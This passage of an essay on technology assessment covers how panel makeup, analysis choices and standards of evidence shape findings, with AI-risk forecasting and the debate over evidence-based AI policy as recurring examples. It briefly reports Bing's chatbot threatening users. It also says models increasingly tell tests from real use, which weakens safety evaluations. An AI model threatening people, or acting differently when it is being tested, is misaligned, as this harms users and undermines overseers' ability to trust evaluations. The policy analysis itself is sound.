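| Chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened |
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024, in million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In every row, the domain experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about green technology. Their higher expectations look like the surgeons' tilt towards their own operation. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate forecasters did not share any particular view of long-term risk, so a parliament can't use these results to decide whether to believe 2.13% or 12%.

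The newest comparable panel shows much less distance between the groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. In a survey in May and June 2026, reported in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

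AI's progress may have persuaded superforecasters to move closer to the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers the same people gave nine months apart about AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society. The superforecasters' rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap. But the experts are also a different group from those in the 2022 tournament, who specialised in risks to humanity. The new panel consists of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff of policy institutes. Some of the convergence since 2022 may therefore come from the different choice of experts.

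The questions also differed, since 50 deaths is far fewer than a tenth of humanity. For a catastrophe on the larger scale by 2100, the median expert in 2026 gave a probability of 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These are close to the 2.13% and 12% that the two groups gave in 2022. Perhaps the groups had disagreed partly about the speed of AI progress, which the superforecasters underestimated, although the 2023 experiment suggests that their disagreement had other causes too.

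Agreement between the groups hasn't made their forecasts reliable. In spring 2026 the experts expected that by the end of the year the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR measured a model at 3.1 hours.

### Balance as a selection rule

Organisers usually limit the influence of any one discipline by mixing several. Hutchings and Raine recommend groups of several specialties because they can take account of more opinions. Some organisers set rules for the mix. The project reported in *A minimum data set*, which chose standard measurements for studies of a disease of the spinal cord in the neck, allowed spinal surgeons no more than half the places on its panel. At least one member in five had to have lived experience, and at least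 half had to come from outside the project's steering committee. Anyone can check whether a panel meets these rules, and the limit on surgeons prevents them from outvoting the other members.

The choice of cap can also decide the finding. On the invented panel of nine, a cap of half would allow at most four radiologists, the median would be 5, and the panel would not endorse the tool. A cap of two thirds would produce the opposite verdict from the same people and the same evidence.

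Organisers also have to know which differences between experts matter. In medicine the answer is usually specialty, but on AI it may not be. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, had 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers among its experts in *Wave 2* (2025). Yet the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the beliefs of these four groups across the first three waves. Disagreement between individual experts nevertheless accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts. A small panel with two members from each field could therefore lean heavily towards optimism or alarm by chance.

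An organiser could balance opinions directly, as the 2023 experiment did with its 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants. This works well for finding out why people disagree, but in an assessment it gives both sides equal weight however good their evidence is. The organiser also fixes the split in advance, so the panel can't report that most experts hold one of the two views.

Being on a panel doesn't guarantee influence either. *Impact of group structure and process on multidisciplinary evidence-based guideline development* (2002) points to the "clear status hierarchies" of medicine, which carry over into panel meetings. *The Impact of Panel Composition and Topic on Stakeholder Perspectives* (2022) compared panels that mixed patients and professionals with panels of only one group. Patients were more likely to change their answers in mixed panels, while professionals were more likely to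 do so among themselves. The patients may have learned something or simply deferred to the professionals. If they deferred, adding two patients to a panel of doctors would do little to change its findings.

Some writers would also include people with no expertise. Sclove (2010), in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, argues that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment obscured the value judgements in its studies and never learned to gather the informed views of laypeople, who tend to be good at explaining such judgements. Citizens' panels usually take two to twelve months, whereas the Office typically needed two years. Sclove has spent years organising and promoting these panels, so, somewhat like the surgeon, he has an interest in recommending them. His argument is strongest for involving laypeople in deciding what to study and how to judge it, and it gives no reason to think they would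 count missed cancers more accurately.

A single summary rating can conceal the mix of professions on a panel, and Herrin and colleagues warn that it may disguise marked disagreements between groups of practitioners. A panel can avoid this with almost no extra work by publishing its ratings by profession. Readers would then see 5.1 from the surgeons and 4.5 from the others, and could decide how much weight to give each.

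### Leaving out people with a stake

Other organisers try to remove the bias by excluding anyone who stands to gain from the result. The angiography survey gives this approach some support. Cardiologists who performed invasive procedures rated angiography higher than other doctors did. Doctors at hospitals that offered the treatments angiography often leads to also rated it higher for uncomplicated cases. An exclusion rule also protects a panel's reputation, since readers may dismiss the whole report if they learn that a product's maker paid one of the members.

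Having a stake in a technology can make experts rate it lower as well as higher. Health maintenance organisations are American insurers that also provide the care, so they save money when their doctors order less of it. Their doctors rated angiography lower than others did. Hutchings and Raine likewise found that people whose own work was subject to performance criteria were more critical of those criteria. A rule that excludes the sellers of a treatment but admits those who pay for it will bias the panel against the treatment. Reputation can be a stake too, since an academic whose reputation depends on having warned about a technology has something to lose if it proves harmless.

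Excluding experts also removes knowledge. Without its three vascular surgeons, the aneurysm panel would have had no members who had performed the operation. Its average rating for necessity would have fallen from about 6.1 to 5.8, and nobody could tell whether the drop came from removing bias or from losing relevant experience.

Excluding company staff from a panel loses the most knowledge when most people who understand a technology work for its makers. The companies that build the most capable AI models employ many of the people who know how the models were trained, what went wrong in testing and how much electricity they used. GAO found that companies disclose little about their energy use, so a panel without company staff may have to rely on outside estimates. Admitting them may not help much, because their contracts can forbid them to reveal the figures. An employee may then influence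 the panel's judgement without adding any facts that the company hasn't already published.

Working in industry may also be the wrong criterion for excluding experts. In the 2025 surveys, industry professionals made much the same forecasts as economists and policy researchers, so excluding them would hardly have changed the results. But the median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of the largest AI companies did. Those leaders have both the best information and the most to gain from being believed, and an outsider can't easily tell which explains the difference.

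A panel can draw on most of what company engineers know without letting them judge the evidence. The engineers would answer the panel's questions in writing, on the record, and take no part in the ratings or the drafting. This works only if some of the remaining members know enough to notice an incomplete answer. The most likely candidates are former employees, who may still own shares in the company and would have to declare them, as the spinal cord researchers required of everyone on their panel.

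If members rate individually, the panel can also calculate its result with and without those who declared an interest. Suppose one of the five radiologists on the invented panel had advised the tool's maker. Without that member's rating, four 8s and four 5s remain, the median is 6.5, and the endorsement fails. The panel need not conclude that the radiologist was biased, but its readers should know that the finding depended on one person.

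## How standards of evidence and methods of analysis move the result

After a panel has settled its question, boundaries and members, its analysts still have to choose a method for analyzing the data, and someone has to decide how strong a result must be before the report calls it a finding. In the invented hospital, one analyst might compare the scans that the AI tool read with those it didn't. Another might first adjust for age, because older patients have more cancers and the hospital may have used the tool mostly on them. Both can defend their methods, and they may get different figures from the same files.

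### Many teams with the same data

Researchers have measured how much such choices affect results by giving many teams the same data and the same question. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and 146,028 player-referee pairs. Two people who didn't know the research question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

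The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference. The median, 1.31, means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, one so large that chance alone would rarely produce it, and nine did not. A parliament that hired one of these teams at random would have had about a two-in-three chance of being told that the effect exists.

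The teams disagreed less than this range suggests. Fifteen of the 29 estimates lay between 1.21 and 1.39, and 27 were above 1. The highest estimate had a margin of error from 0.11 to 78.66, so it is almost uninformative. The teams' conclusions differed more than their estimates. For example, two teams arrived at 1.21. One treated the observations as unrelated, got a margin of error from 1.20 to 1.21 and found a significant effect. The other allowed for observations of the same person tending to be alike and got a margin from 0.97 to 1.46, so it couldn't rule out that skin tone made no difference.

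The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or league. Silberzahn and colleagues found that neither the analysts' prior beliefs, nor their expertise, nor the ratings other teams gave their methods explained the spread in results. The more expert teams found a significant effect somewhat more often (78% against 68%), but their estimates varied just as much.

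Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular region of the brain was active. According to *The Failure of Blobology*, 84% of the teams said yes to one question and about 6% said yes to some others, but between a fifth and two fifths said yes to five of them. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* notes that no two teams had prepared the images in the same way. Many teams had still produced similar maps of brain activity at an earlier stage, so part of the disagreement arose only when they turned a map into a yes or a no.

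Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, looked more closely at why teams differ. They gave 73 teams survey answers from 31 countries and asked whether more immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. They then catalogued the teams' choices and checked how much of the spread in results those choices explained.

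The teams produced 1,253 estimates. A little more than half did not differ significantly from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams gave two overall conclusions, for a total of 89. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 held that it could not be tested with the data. The choices that at least three teams made, together with the researchers' expertise and attitudes, left 95.2% of the variation in the estimates unexplained.

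The teams started from the same survey, so that variation must still come from something they did, including their mistakes. Their choices probably affect the result in combination. When Breznau and colleagues simulated 2,304 analyses by computer, 23 known choices still explained only about 16% of the variation. A report can therefore list all its methods without showing which way the result would have gone under other methods.

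Some of the spread in results comes from the question. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that Breznau and colleagues had supplied two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, so the teams were really testing several hypotheses. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, replied that they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

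*One data set, many analysts* makes a similar complaint about the football study, whose question did not specify whether to adjust for a player's league or position. A team that adjusts for position asks whether referees treat dark-skinned and light-skinned players in the same position differently, while a team that does not adjust asks whether dark-skinned players get more red cards for any reason. The complaint is fair, but parliamentary committees often ask questions just as vague.

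Other studies are more reassuring. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 teams analysed the same measurements of brain activity, and at least 80% of them agreed on five of seven hypotheses about a group of people. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) is a better guide to ordinary research, because it used a random sample of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts independently re-examine one claim from each. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same number as the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion and 2% found the opposite. The other 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive. Readers of a single analysis can therefore trust the direction of its result more than the size.

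### Whether analysts' opinions affect their methods

The spread is a bigger worry for political advice if it follows the analysts' politics. Before the 73 teams began, the organisers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between the answers and the results. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the same records in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* and found one. Of the estimates from teams that wanted tougher laws, 11.9% were significantly negative, compared with 2.8% of those from teams that wanted more relaxed laws. Borjas and Breznau argued that the earlier analysis had hidden the link by holding the teams' methods constant, because opinions affected the results through the choice of methods. Five design choices accounted for about two thirds of the difference between the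 two groups.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reply that this result depends on a coding error that dropped 80 data points from four teams, and that the effect is no longer significant once the error is corrected. Borjas and Breznau, in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), deny that there was an error. Only a few teams wanted tougher laws, so a small change in the data can matter a lot, and the question remains open.

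Although an assessment office can't hire 73 teams, it can rerun its own calculation under each combination of the main choices it considers defensible and publish the range. Breznau and colleagues warn that this starts from one team's way of working, so it will miss choices the team doesn't notice it is making. A second team that hasn't seen the first team's result would catch some of them.

### How much evidence is enough

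In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, that scientists have to make value judgements when they decide what to accept as a finding. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison with the hypothesis that a machine's belt buckles are not faulty. We would want much stronger evidence for the first. Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, together with the harm each error would do.

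A simple rule sets a threshold for "enough" evidence. Let *p* be the probability that a technology causes some harm, *F* the loss from a false alarm, when a government acts but the harm isn't real, and *M* the loss from a miss, when it fails to act and the harm is real. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *F* from acting and *p* × *M* from not acting, so acting has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*).

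Suppose doctors suspect that the AI tool overlooks cancers on scans from an old type of machine. Withdrawing the tool for those scans would cost 1 million dollars if the suspicion is wrong, and keeping it would cost 9 million if the suspicion is right. The hospital should withdraw it if the probability that the suspicion is right is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If the costs were 3 million and 1 million respectively, the threshold would be 75%. So if the evidence makes the suspicion 30% likely, the hospital should withdraw the tool in the first case but keep it in the second.

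The usual 5% level of statistical significance does not depend on these consequences. It limits how often researchers report an effect when none exists, and the limit is the same for belt buckles and poisons.

Rudner's argument applies to any body that has to give a plain verdict. For example, when the EPA concluded that glyphosate was "not likely" to cause cancer, it had to decide how much doubt those words allowed.

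### Reporting the probability instead

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report how probable it is and let other people decide what to do. He added that no single verdict could suit everyone, because a doctor inoculating a child needs to be surer that a batch of polio vaccine is safe than a vet inoculating a monkey.

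Leaving the threshold for action to readers works well when researchers can give a probability and readers know what they would lose by acting or not acting. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and AI experts put it at 12%. A parliament that would act at a probability of 1% should act on either figure, and one that would act only at 25% should act on neither. Only a parliament whose threshold lies between the two forecasts, say at 10%, has to decide which group to believe.

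Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% accepts the claim that it is 30%, and so still has to decide whether the evidence for that claim is strong enough. Jeffrey thought that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement about it. He is probably right about a person's private opinion, but an assessment office has to publish a figure, and its staff have to decide when they have checked it enough.

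Heather Douglas found the same problem at an earlier stage of research, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) and *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). Researchers have to classify what they see and choose a model before they can calculate a probability, and errors at those steps have consequences too. One of Douglas's examples was a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a poisonous industrial by-product. Different groups of pathologists later examined the same slides of the rats' livers and counted different numbers of tumours.

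Suppose that pathologists find 12 clear and 6 doubtful tumours among rats that ate a chemical, and 8 clear and 2 doubtful ones among an equal number that didn't. If they count the doubtful cases, the totals are 18 and 10, so the exposed rats have 80% more tumours. If they leave them out, the totals are 12 and 8, or 50% more. Pathologists who mainly fear missing a poison have a reason to count the doubtful cases, while those who mainly fear condemning a useful chemical have a reason to leave them out. A minister who receives only a final probability can't tell whether they were counted. Douglas argues in the 2009 book that values may help decide how much uncertainty is tolerable, but never count as evidence for a claim.

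The argument holds whenever researchers settle the doubtful cases and report one number, but they don't have to settle them. Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) uses this point to defend the ideal that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a claim. Betz advises hedging, by giving a range, saying only what is possible, or stating what follows if some assumption is true. The pathologists could report 50% to 80% more tumours, depending on how the doubtful cases are classified. Such a statement can be as secure as the everyday facts that nobody doubts, so accepting it doesn't require anyone to weigh the consequences of a mistake.

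Hedging answers Rudner's argument, and in a case as simple as this one it answers Douglas's too. It is less useful when the range extends from well below the reader's threshold to well above it, because the reader then learns only that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. That may be true and worth knowing, but hedging can also tempt cautious researchers to widen every range until nobody can fault them.

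Researchers can't report a result for every combination of choices. Twenty yes-or-no choices have more than a million combinations, and Breznau and colleagues counted 166 distinct decisions in their study. Researchers therefore have to pick which choices to vary. The sensible way is to ask which mistakes would matter most, which is a value judgement. That judgement affects the result less than a hidden choice would, because readers can see the range of results and ask what happens under an assumption the researchers left out.

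### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments face Rudner's question whenever they decide whether to regulate AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence of their risks comes slowly. A government that acts early may commit itself to measures that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

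Hardly anyone objects to basing policy on evidence, but people disagree about how much evidence a measure needs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced AI models and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others argued that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments make major policy commitments.

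In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that high standards of evidence favour delay, because the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and a new kind of harm leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Companies also have a reason not to look for dangers, because lawyers warn them that an engineer's written concerns could be used against them in a lawsuit.

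Casper and colleagues also point to tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which spent years asking for more proof. The comparison shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but people with no financial stake make the same demand, and sometimes they are right. The argument about the biased sample is stronger. If nobody has looked for a harm, the lack of evidence for it should hardly lower anyone's estimate of how likely it is.

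The proposal by Casper and colleagues depends on a distinction between rules about what developers may do with AI systems, such as a ban, and rules about how they do it, such as a duty to register a model or report incidents. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt the other rules now, because those rules produce the missing evidence. The threshold rule supports part of this argument. The values of *F* and *M* in the following table are invented, and the last column is *F* / (*F* + *M*).

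| Measure | Cost if the danger isn't real (*F*) | Net loss prevented if it is real (*M*) | Worth taking if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register large models | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Require outside tests | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Ban the models | 50 | 100 | 33% |

The ban needs the strongest evidence, as both sides would expect. But registration, which costs much less than testing, needs stronger evidence than testing does, because a register prevents little harm by itself. So a low cost isn't enough to show that a measure is worth taking.

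The table leaves out the value of information, which is what Casper and colleagues care about most. Suppose the danger has a probability of 20%. This is below 33%, so the government doesn't ban the models, and its expected loss is 0.2 × 100, or 20. A perfect test would let it avoid that loss by banning the models only if the danger was real, so the test would be worth up to 20. Actual tests are imperfect and so worth less, but a danger can be too unlikely to justify a ban and still be worth investigating.

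A rule that demands strong evidence for costly measures takes account of false alarms but not of misses. If the loss in the last row were 4,950 instead of 100, the threshold for a ban would fall from 33% to 1%. This is why people who fear human extinction can support very costly measures on modest evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such reasoning in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) because there are no past cases to check a probability estimate against. If they are right, neither the rule nor Jeffrey's advice is much help here. The government still has to choose a policy, and leaving things as they are is sensible only if the danger is unlikely enough.

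Several researchers who wrote the 2024 article have since joined others in asking governments to help produce evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before models are released, make large companies publish more about their safety practices, track harms after release, and give legal protection to independent researchers who test companies' models in good faith. They acknowledge that people have used calls for evidence to justify inaction. Casper and colleagues list many of the same measures. The remaining disagreement seems to be mostly about what to do if the evidence stays unclear.

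The same group recommends focusing on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines. The choice of baseline affects the finding, as it did in the comparison between one radiologist and two. If assessors compare each new model only with the one before, five models in a row could each raise the chance of an attack by 2 percentage points, and the assessors would report five small increases but never the total of 10 points.

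The group also favours rules that fix in advance which evidence will lead to which response. Some AI companies have adopted such rules for their own models. People who disagree about when the evidence will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on such a rule. They also have to choose the standard of evidence before they know which side the evidence will support.

A standard of evidence also determines what happens when tests are inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A government that required proof of harm could have read the same results as a reason to do nothing. More testing may not resolve the uncertainty, because models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a reassuring result is weaker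 evidence than it used to be.

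## Whether a finding can be impartial when its question was not

The hospital that bought the AI tool has an interest in asking whether a radiologist finds more cancers with it than without it. In the earlier example, the radiologist found 540 with the tool and 500 without. The hospital's interest is no reason to doubt that count, just as the committee's motives were no reason to doubt the welfare claims. But it may explain why the hospital never compared the tool with a second radiologist, who would have raised the total to 550. For more than a century, philosophers have disagreed about whether such an omission only makes a finding less useful or also less well founded.

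### The case for keeping them apart

A person's reason for asking a question, even a selfish one, is not evidence for any particular answer. In the early 1900s the Guinness brewery needed to judge its ingredients from a handful of samples, and one of its chemists, William Gosset, worked out how far to trust such small samples. He published the method in 1908 under the name "Student". Medical researchers still use it to compare small groups of patients, and nobody thinks they should first examine the brewery's motives.

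The German sociologist Max Weber gave this position its classic form in a 1904 essay on objectivity in social science. He accepted that scholars rely on their values to choose a subject, because the facts about any society are endless. A historian of capitalism, for example, picks out the few that seem significant to people who live under it. But Weber denied that those values could determine what caused what. He wrote that a correct proof should convince even a reader in China, meaning someone who shared none of a European scholar's ideals. He thought people could learn from science what they were able to do, what they would have to give up to do it and whether their aims were compatible, but not what they should want.

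Weber even thought that a strong bias could be useful at the start. In a later essay he saw no objection to an anarchist, who rejects law altogether, teaching it at a university, because someone outside the legal system might notice problems in basic assumptions that other lawyers take for granted. By the same reasoning, a campaigner against AI in hospitals may be the first to ask whether radiologists lose their skills when they use it. If the campaigner then tests this properly, the result is as good as anyone else's.

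Philosophers of science later described this as a difference between two stages, the "context of discovery", in which people think up hypotheses, and the "context of justification", in which they test them. Hans Reichenbach and Carl Hempel built an argument on this difference that Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Impact of Theorizing*, calls the "Confinement Defense". They granted that all sorts of biases influence which theories scientists propose, but held that careful testing removes the bias before anyone accepts a theory.

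There is also a political argument for separation. In *The Separation of Facts and Values*, the American physicist Kantrowitz recalls that science won some independence during the Renaissance and could then state facts uncomfortable to "arbiters of values", such as that the earth is not the centre of the universe. In 1967 he had proposed an institution, later known as the science court, in which experts on opposite sides would argue only the factual part of a public dispute before scientific judges. The worry behind such proposals is serious. If a finding were only as good as the motives for its question, powerful people could dismiss any unwelcome result by pointing to whoever had asked for it. For example, the maker of the AI tool could dismiss the 25 late diagnoses because a critic of the tool had wanted them counted.

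Hugh Lacey defends a narrower version in *Is Science Value Free?* (1999), which separates impartiality from neutrality. Scientists are impartial if they accept a theory only because it fits the evidence and meets other standards of good theory better than its rivals do. Science is neutral if its accepted theories, taken together, are about equally useful to people with different values. Lacey thinks modern science is often impartial without being neutral. In later work he used genetically modified crops as his main example. Biologists can show impartially that a modified plant resists an insect, but they have mostly studied the plant's genes and yield, and much less its effects on the soil or the village. Their results therefore help a large farm that buys new seed every year more than a smallholder who saves seed and grows several crops together.

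Lacey also points out that researchers who have studied only modified crops can say impartially that these resist insects, but not that there is no better way to feed people, because nobody has studied the alternatives as thoroughly. In the hospital, the claim that the tool finds 40 more cancers than a radiologist alone is well supported whoever asked the question, but the claim that it is the best way to find more cancers is unsupported until somebody has tried the second radiologist.

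### Judging a theory against the rivals at hand

In *Gender and the Biological Sciences* (1994), Kathleen Okruhlik turns that difficulty into a general argument against the Confinement Defense. She starts from the premise that scientists compare a theory only with rivals that somebody has already worked out in enough detail to test. Suppose that men in a deeply sexist culture have produced every existing theory of female behaviour. Scientists could then choose among these theories with perfect fairness and still end up with the best of the sexist ones. That theory would also look stronger with each test it passed.

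Okruhlik gives an example from the study of human origins. Anthropologists used to assume that hunting by men had driven human evolution, and they interpreted ancient stone tools accordingly. Other researchers then estimated that women gathering plants had supplied up to 80% of the diet in societies once called hunter-gatherer. On that view, tool use might have begun much earlier, with sticks and reeds that women used to dig and carry food and that have not survived. Okruhlik doesn't claim that the second account is true, but it matters to the argument because the old assumption had gone largely unnoticed until a rival appeared.

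Failing to test a rival explanation can also distort an experiment. The primatologist C. R. Carpenter studied what kept order in a group of rhesus monkeys by removing the dominant males. He did not remove other members of the group for comparison, so he could not have told whether any effect came from losing a leader or from losing any familiar animal. The design therefore favoured the theory that dominant males hold a group together, even if the observations were read correctly.

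Okruhlik keeps both the distinction between discovery and justification and the ideal of objectivity. She thinks the feminist theories she discusses are better supported than their sexist rivals, not merely different stories. Her remedy is a scientific community with more varied members, since a fair-minded individual can't be expected to think of every alternative. Organisers of assessment panels therefore have a reason besides the balance of votes to include a sociologist, who may propose an explanation the radiologists would never have considered.

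The book review *Biology and Society* grants that there is "something right" in the argument but points out that Okruhlik often chose cases in which the evidence was thin enough to fit many theories. Where evidence is abundant, a bad theory may fail even without a good rival. This objection is fair for chemistry but applies less to technology assessment, where much of the evidence concerns things that haven't happened yet.

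Dellsén has a more basic objection. Okruhlik assumes that scientists can conclude only that one theory is better than its rivals, but scientists often say how likely a theory is to be true. If they can do that, a defender of separation may reply that a theory deserves the same probability whichever rivals people have thought of. Dellsén therefore rebuilds the argument on a different premise, that learning of a plausible alternative is itself a reason to be less sure of a theory. In the decade after 1905, for example, physicists lost confidence in Hendrik Lorentz's theory that light travels through an invisible ether. They had gained hardly any new experimental evidence against it, but they had learned of Einstein's theory of relativity, which explained the same observations.

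The probabilities of all the possible explanations must add up to 100%. Suppose the hospital's radiologists start missing more cancers after the tool arrives, and the management appoints a panel to find out why. The panel gives a probability of 60% to faulty software, 30% to poor training and 10% to anything it hasn't thought of. A nurse then mentions that the management has raised the number of scans each radiologist must read in a day. Without examining any more scans, the panel finds this explanation plausible and gives it 25%, with 5% for anything else. That leaves 70% for the first two explanations instead of 90%. If the panel lowers both in proportion, faulty software falls from 60% to about 47% and poor training from 30% to about 23%. A hospital that would replace the software at anything above 50% should now keep it.

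A panel of managers might never have thought of the workload, and then its 60% would have been too high even if every member had reasoned honestly. The set of explanations considered can therefore affect how well supported a finding is, which Weber's distinction does not allow for. This problem affects conclusions about which explanation is probably right, but it does not change the number of missed cancers.

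People can also invent rival explanations to create doubt. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that lung cancer might cause smoking, because the early disease could produce an irritation that made people want a cigarette. Fisher smoked, disliked government regulation and received a fee from the tobacco industry. Dellsén thinks it at least plausible that these influenced him. But Fisher's motives were no better a guide to whether he was right than Guinness's were to whether Gosset's method was sound. The proper response was to ask how plausible the suggestion was and test it, and decades of research on smokers have gone against it.

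Once someone has thought of a rival hypothesis, somebody must spend money and years investigating it. Kevin Elliott and Daniel McKaughan (2009) examined this stage in *How Values in Scientific Discovery and Pursuit Alter Theory Appraisal*, using examples from pollution research. They identified three ways in which values influence which theories later look well supported: through the choice of projects, the design of experiments, and the creation and further investigation of hypotheses. Proposing a new hypothesis, they wrote, can turn facts that had seemed irrelevant into "crucial pieces of evidence".

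Suppose traffic and a chemical in furniture look equally promising as explanations for a rise in asthma. A transport ministry pays for twenty careful studies of traffic, and nobody pays for any of the chemical. Ten years later, an impartial reviewer will report strong evidence about traffic and no evidence about the chemical. Both statements are correct, but a minister may well take the second to mean that the chemical is harmless. The reviewer can easily prevent that misunderstanding by adding that nobody has studied the chemical, but only if the reviewer has thought of the chemical in the first place.

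### When values decide the answer in advance

Some writers on technology assessment would give up the contrast between facts and values altogether. Settle (1976), in *The Bicentenary of Technology Assessment*, held that assessment has "an irreducible moral component". Michalos went further and judged that relying on the contrast could be both useless and "self-defeating". Relying on it might be self-defeating if, for example, an office promised reports free of values and a critic then found values in them. The review of 30 German studies found references to values in every one.

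An assessment's vocabulary alone makes such a promise hard to keep. Calling the 25 late diagnoses a "side effect" of the tool implies that the 40 extra cancers it finds are what matters. Grunwald wrote in 1999 that an assessor's choice of terms brings value judgements into any description. Grunwald and Frigo return to that passage in *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (2026), and Grunwald now reports wide agreement that assessors have to deal with values openly.

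But using words that mix fact and judgement doesn't make every statement a matter of opinion. "Wrongful refusal" contains a judgement, yet once the law has defined which welfare claims officials must accept, even people who dislike the law can count the refusals that break it. Without any distinction between facts and values, it would also be hard to say what is wrong with a sponsor who changes the count. Michalos's warning is sound advice against sorting a whole report into neutral and political chapters, but it isn't a good reason to stop asking whether the evidence supports a particular sentence.

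Elizabeth Anderson proposed a more useful test in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* (2004). She accepted that researchers' values influence their work at many points, and asked whether those values guarantee the answer before they collect any evidence. Her main case was research on divorce. Judith Wallerstein, a psychologist, regarded divorce as a trauma and concentrated on its harms. Abigail Stewart and colleagues regarded it as a change that could bring losses and gains, and asked families about both. Values influenced both teams, but in Anderson's account Stewart's approach had an advantage because it could have found losses as well as gains, while Wallerstein's gave families little opportunity to report that they were better off.

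The nineteenth-century attempts to prove that women were less intelligent than men, which Okruhlik recounts, fail this test because the researchers were willing to revise every part of their theory except its conclusion. They began with the size of the brain, but by that measure elephants would be cleverer than people. They tried the brain's weight relative to the body's, found that this favoured women, and dropped it. They then turned to the frontal lobes, which they thought were larger in men. When newer research located intelligence in the parietal lobes, which they had thought were larger in women, they re-evaluated the data and found that women's parietal lobes were smaller.

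Some of the questions that committees put to assessors also fail Anderson's test. For example, asking which safeguards would make the AI tool acceptable fails because no permitted answer rejects the tool. Asking whether a radiologist finds more cancers with the tool passes, because the count could have been 480 instead of 540. But it passes even though the hospital left out the second radiologist, which shows a weakness in applying the test to a single question. A study can be open to both answers and still compare the tool only with a convenient alternative, so Okruhlik's complaint still applies.

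A study's design can also make a finding likely without guaranteeing it, often through the study's size. Suppose a program that recommends drug doses seriously harms one patient in 1,000. A trial with 300 patients has about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of recording no such harm. With 3,000 patients the chance falls to 5%. If the program's maker pays for the smaller trial, the researchers will probably report "no harm observed" whether or not the program is dangerous, even if they are completely honest and the maker doesn't dictate the result. So a reader should ask how likely the study was to find the harm if there was one. Statisticians can often calculate this, which is one of the few ways to measure how slanted a design was.

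### Three models of advice and the honest broker

Within technology assessment, the argument has mainly been about what an adviser may claim to be. Grunwald's answer draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who in the 1960s described three ways for experts and politicians to divide their work.

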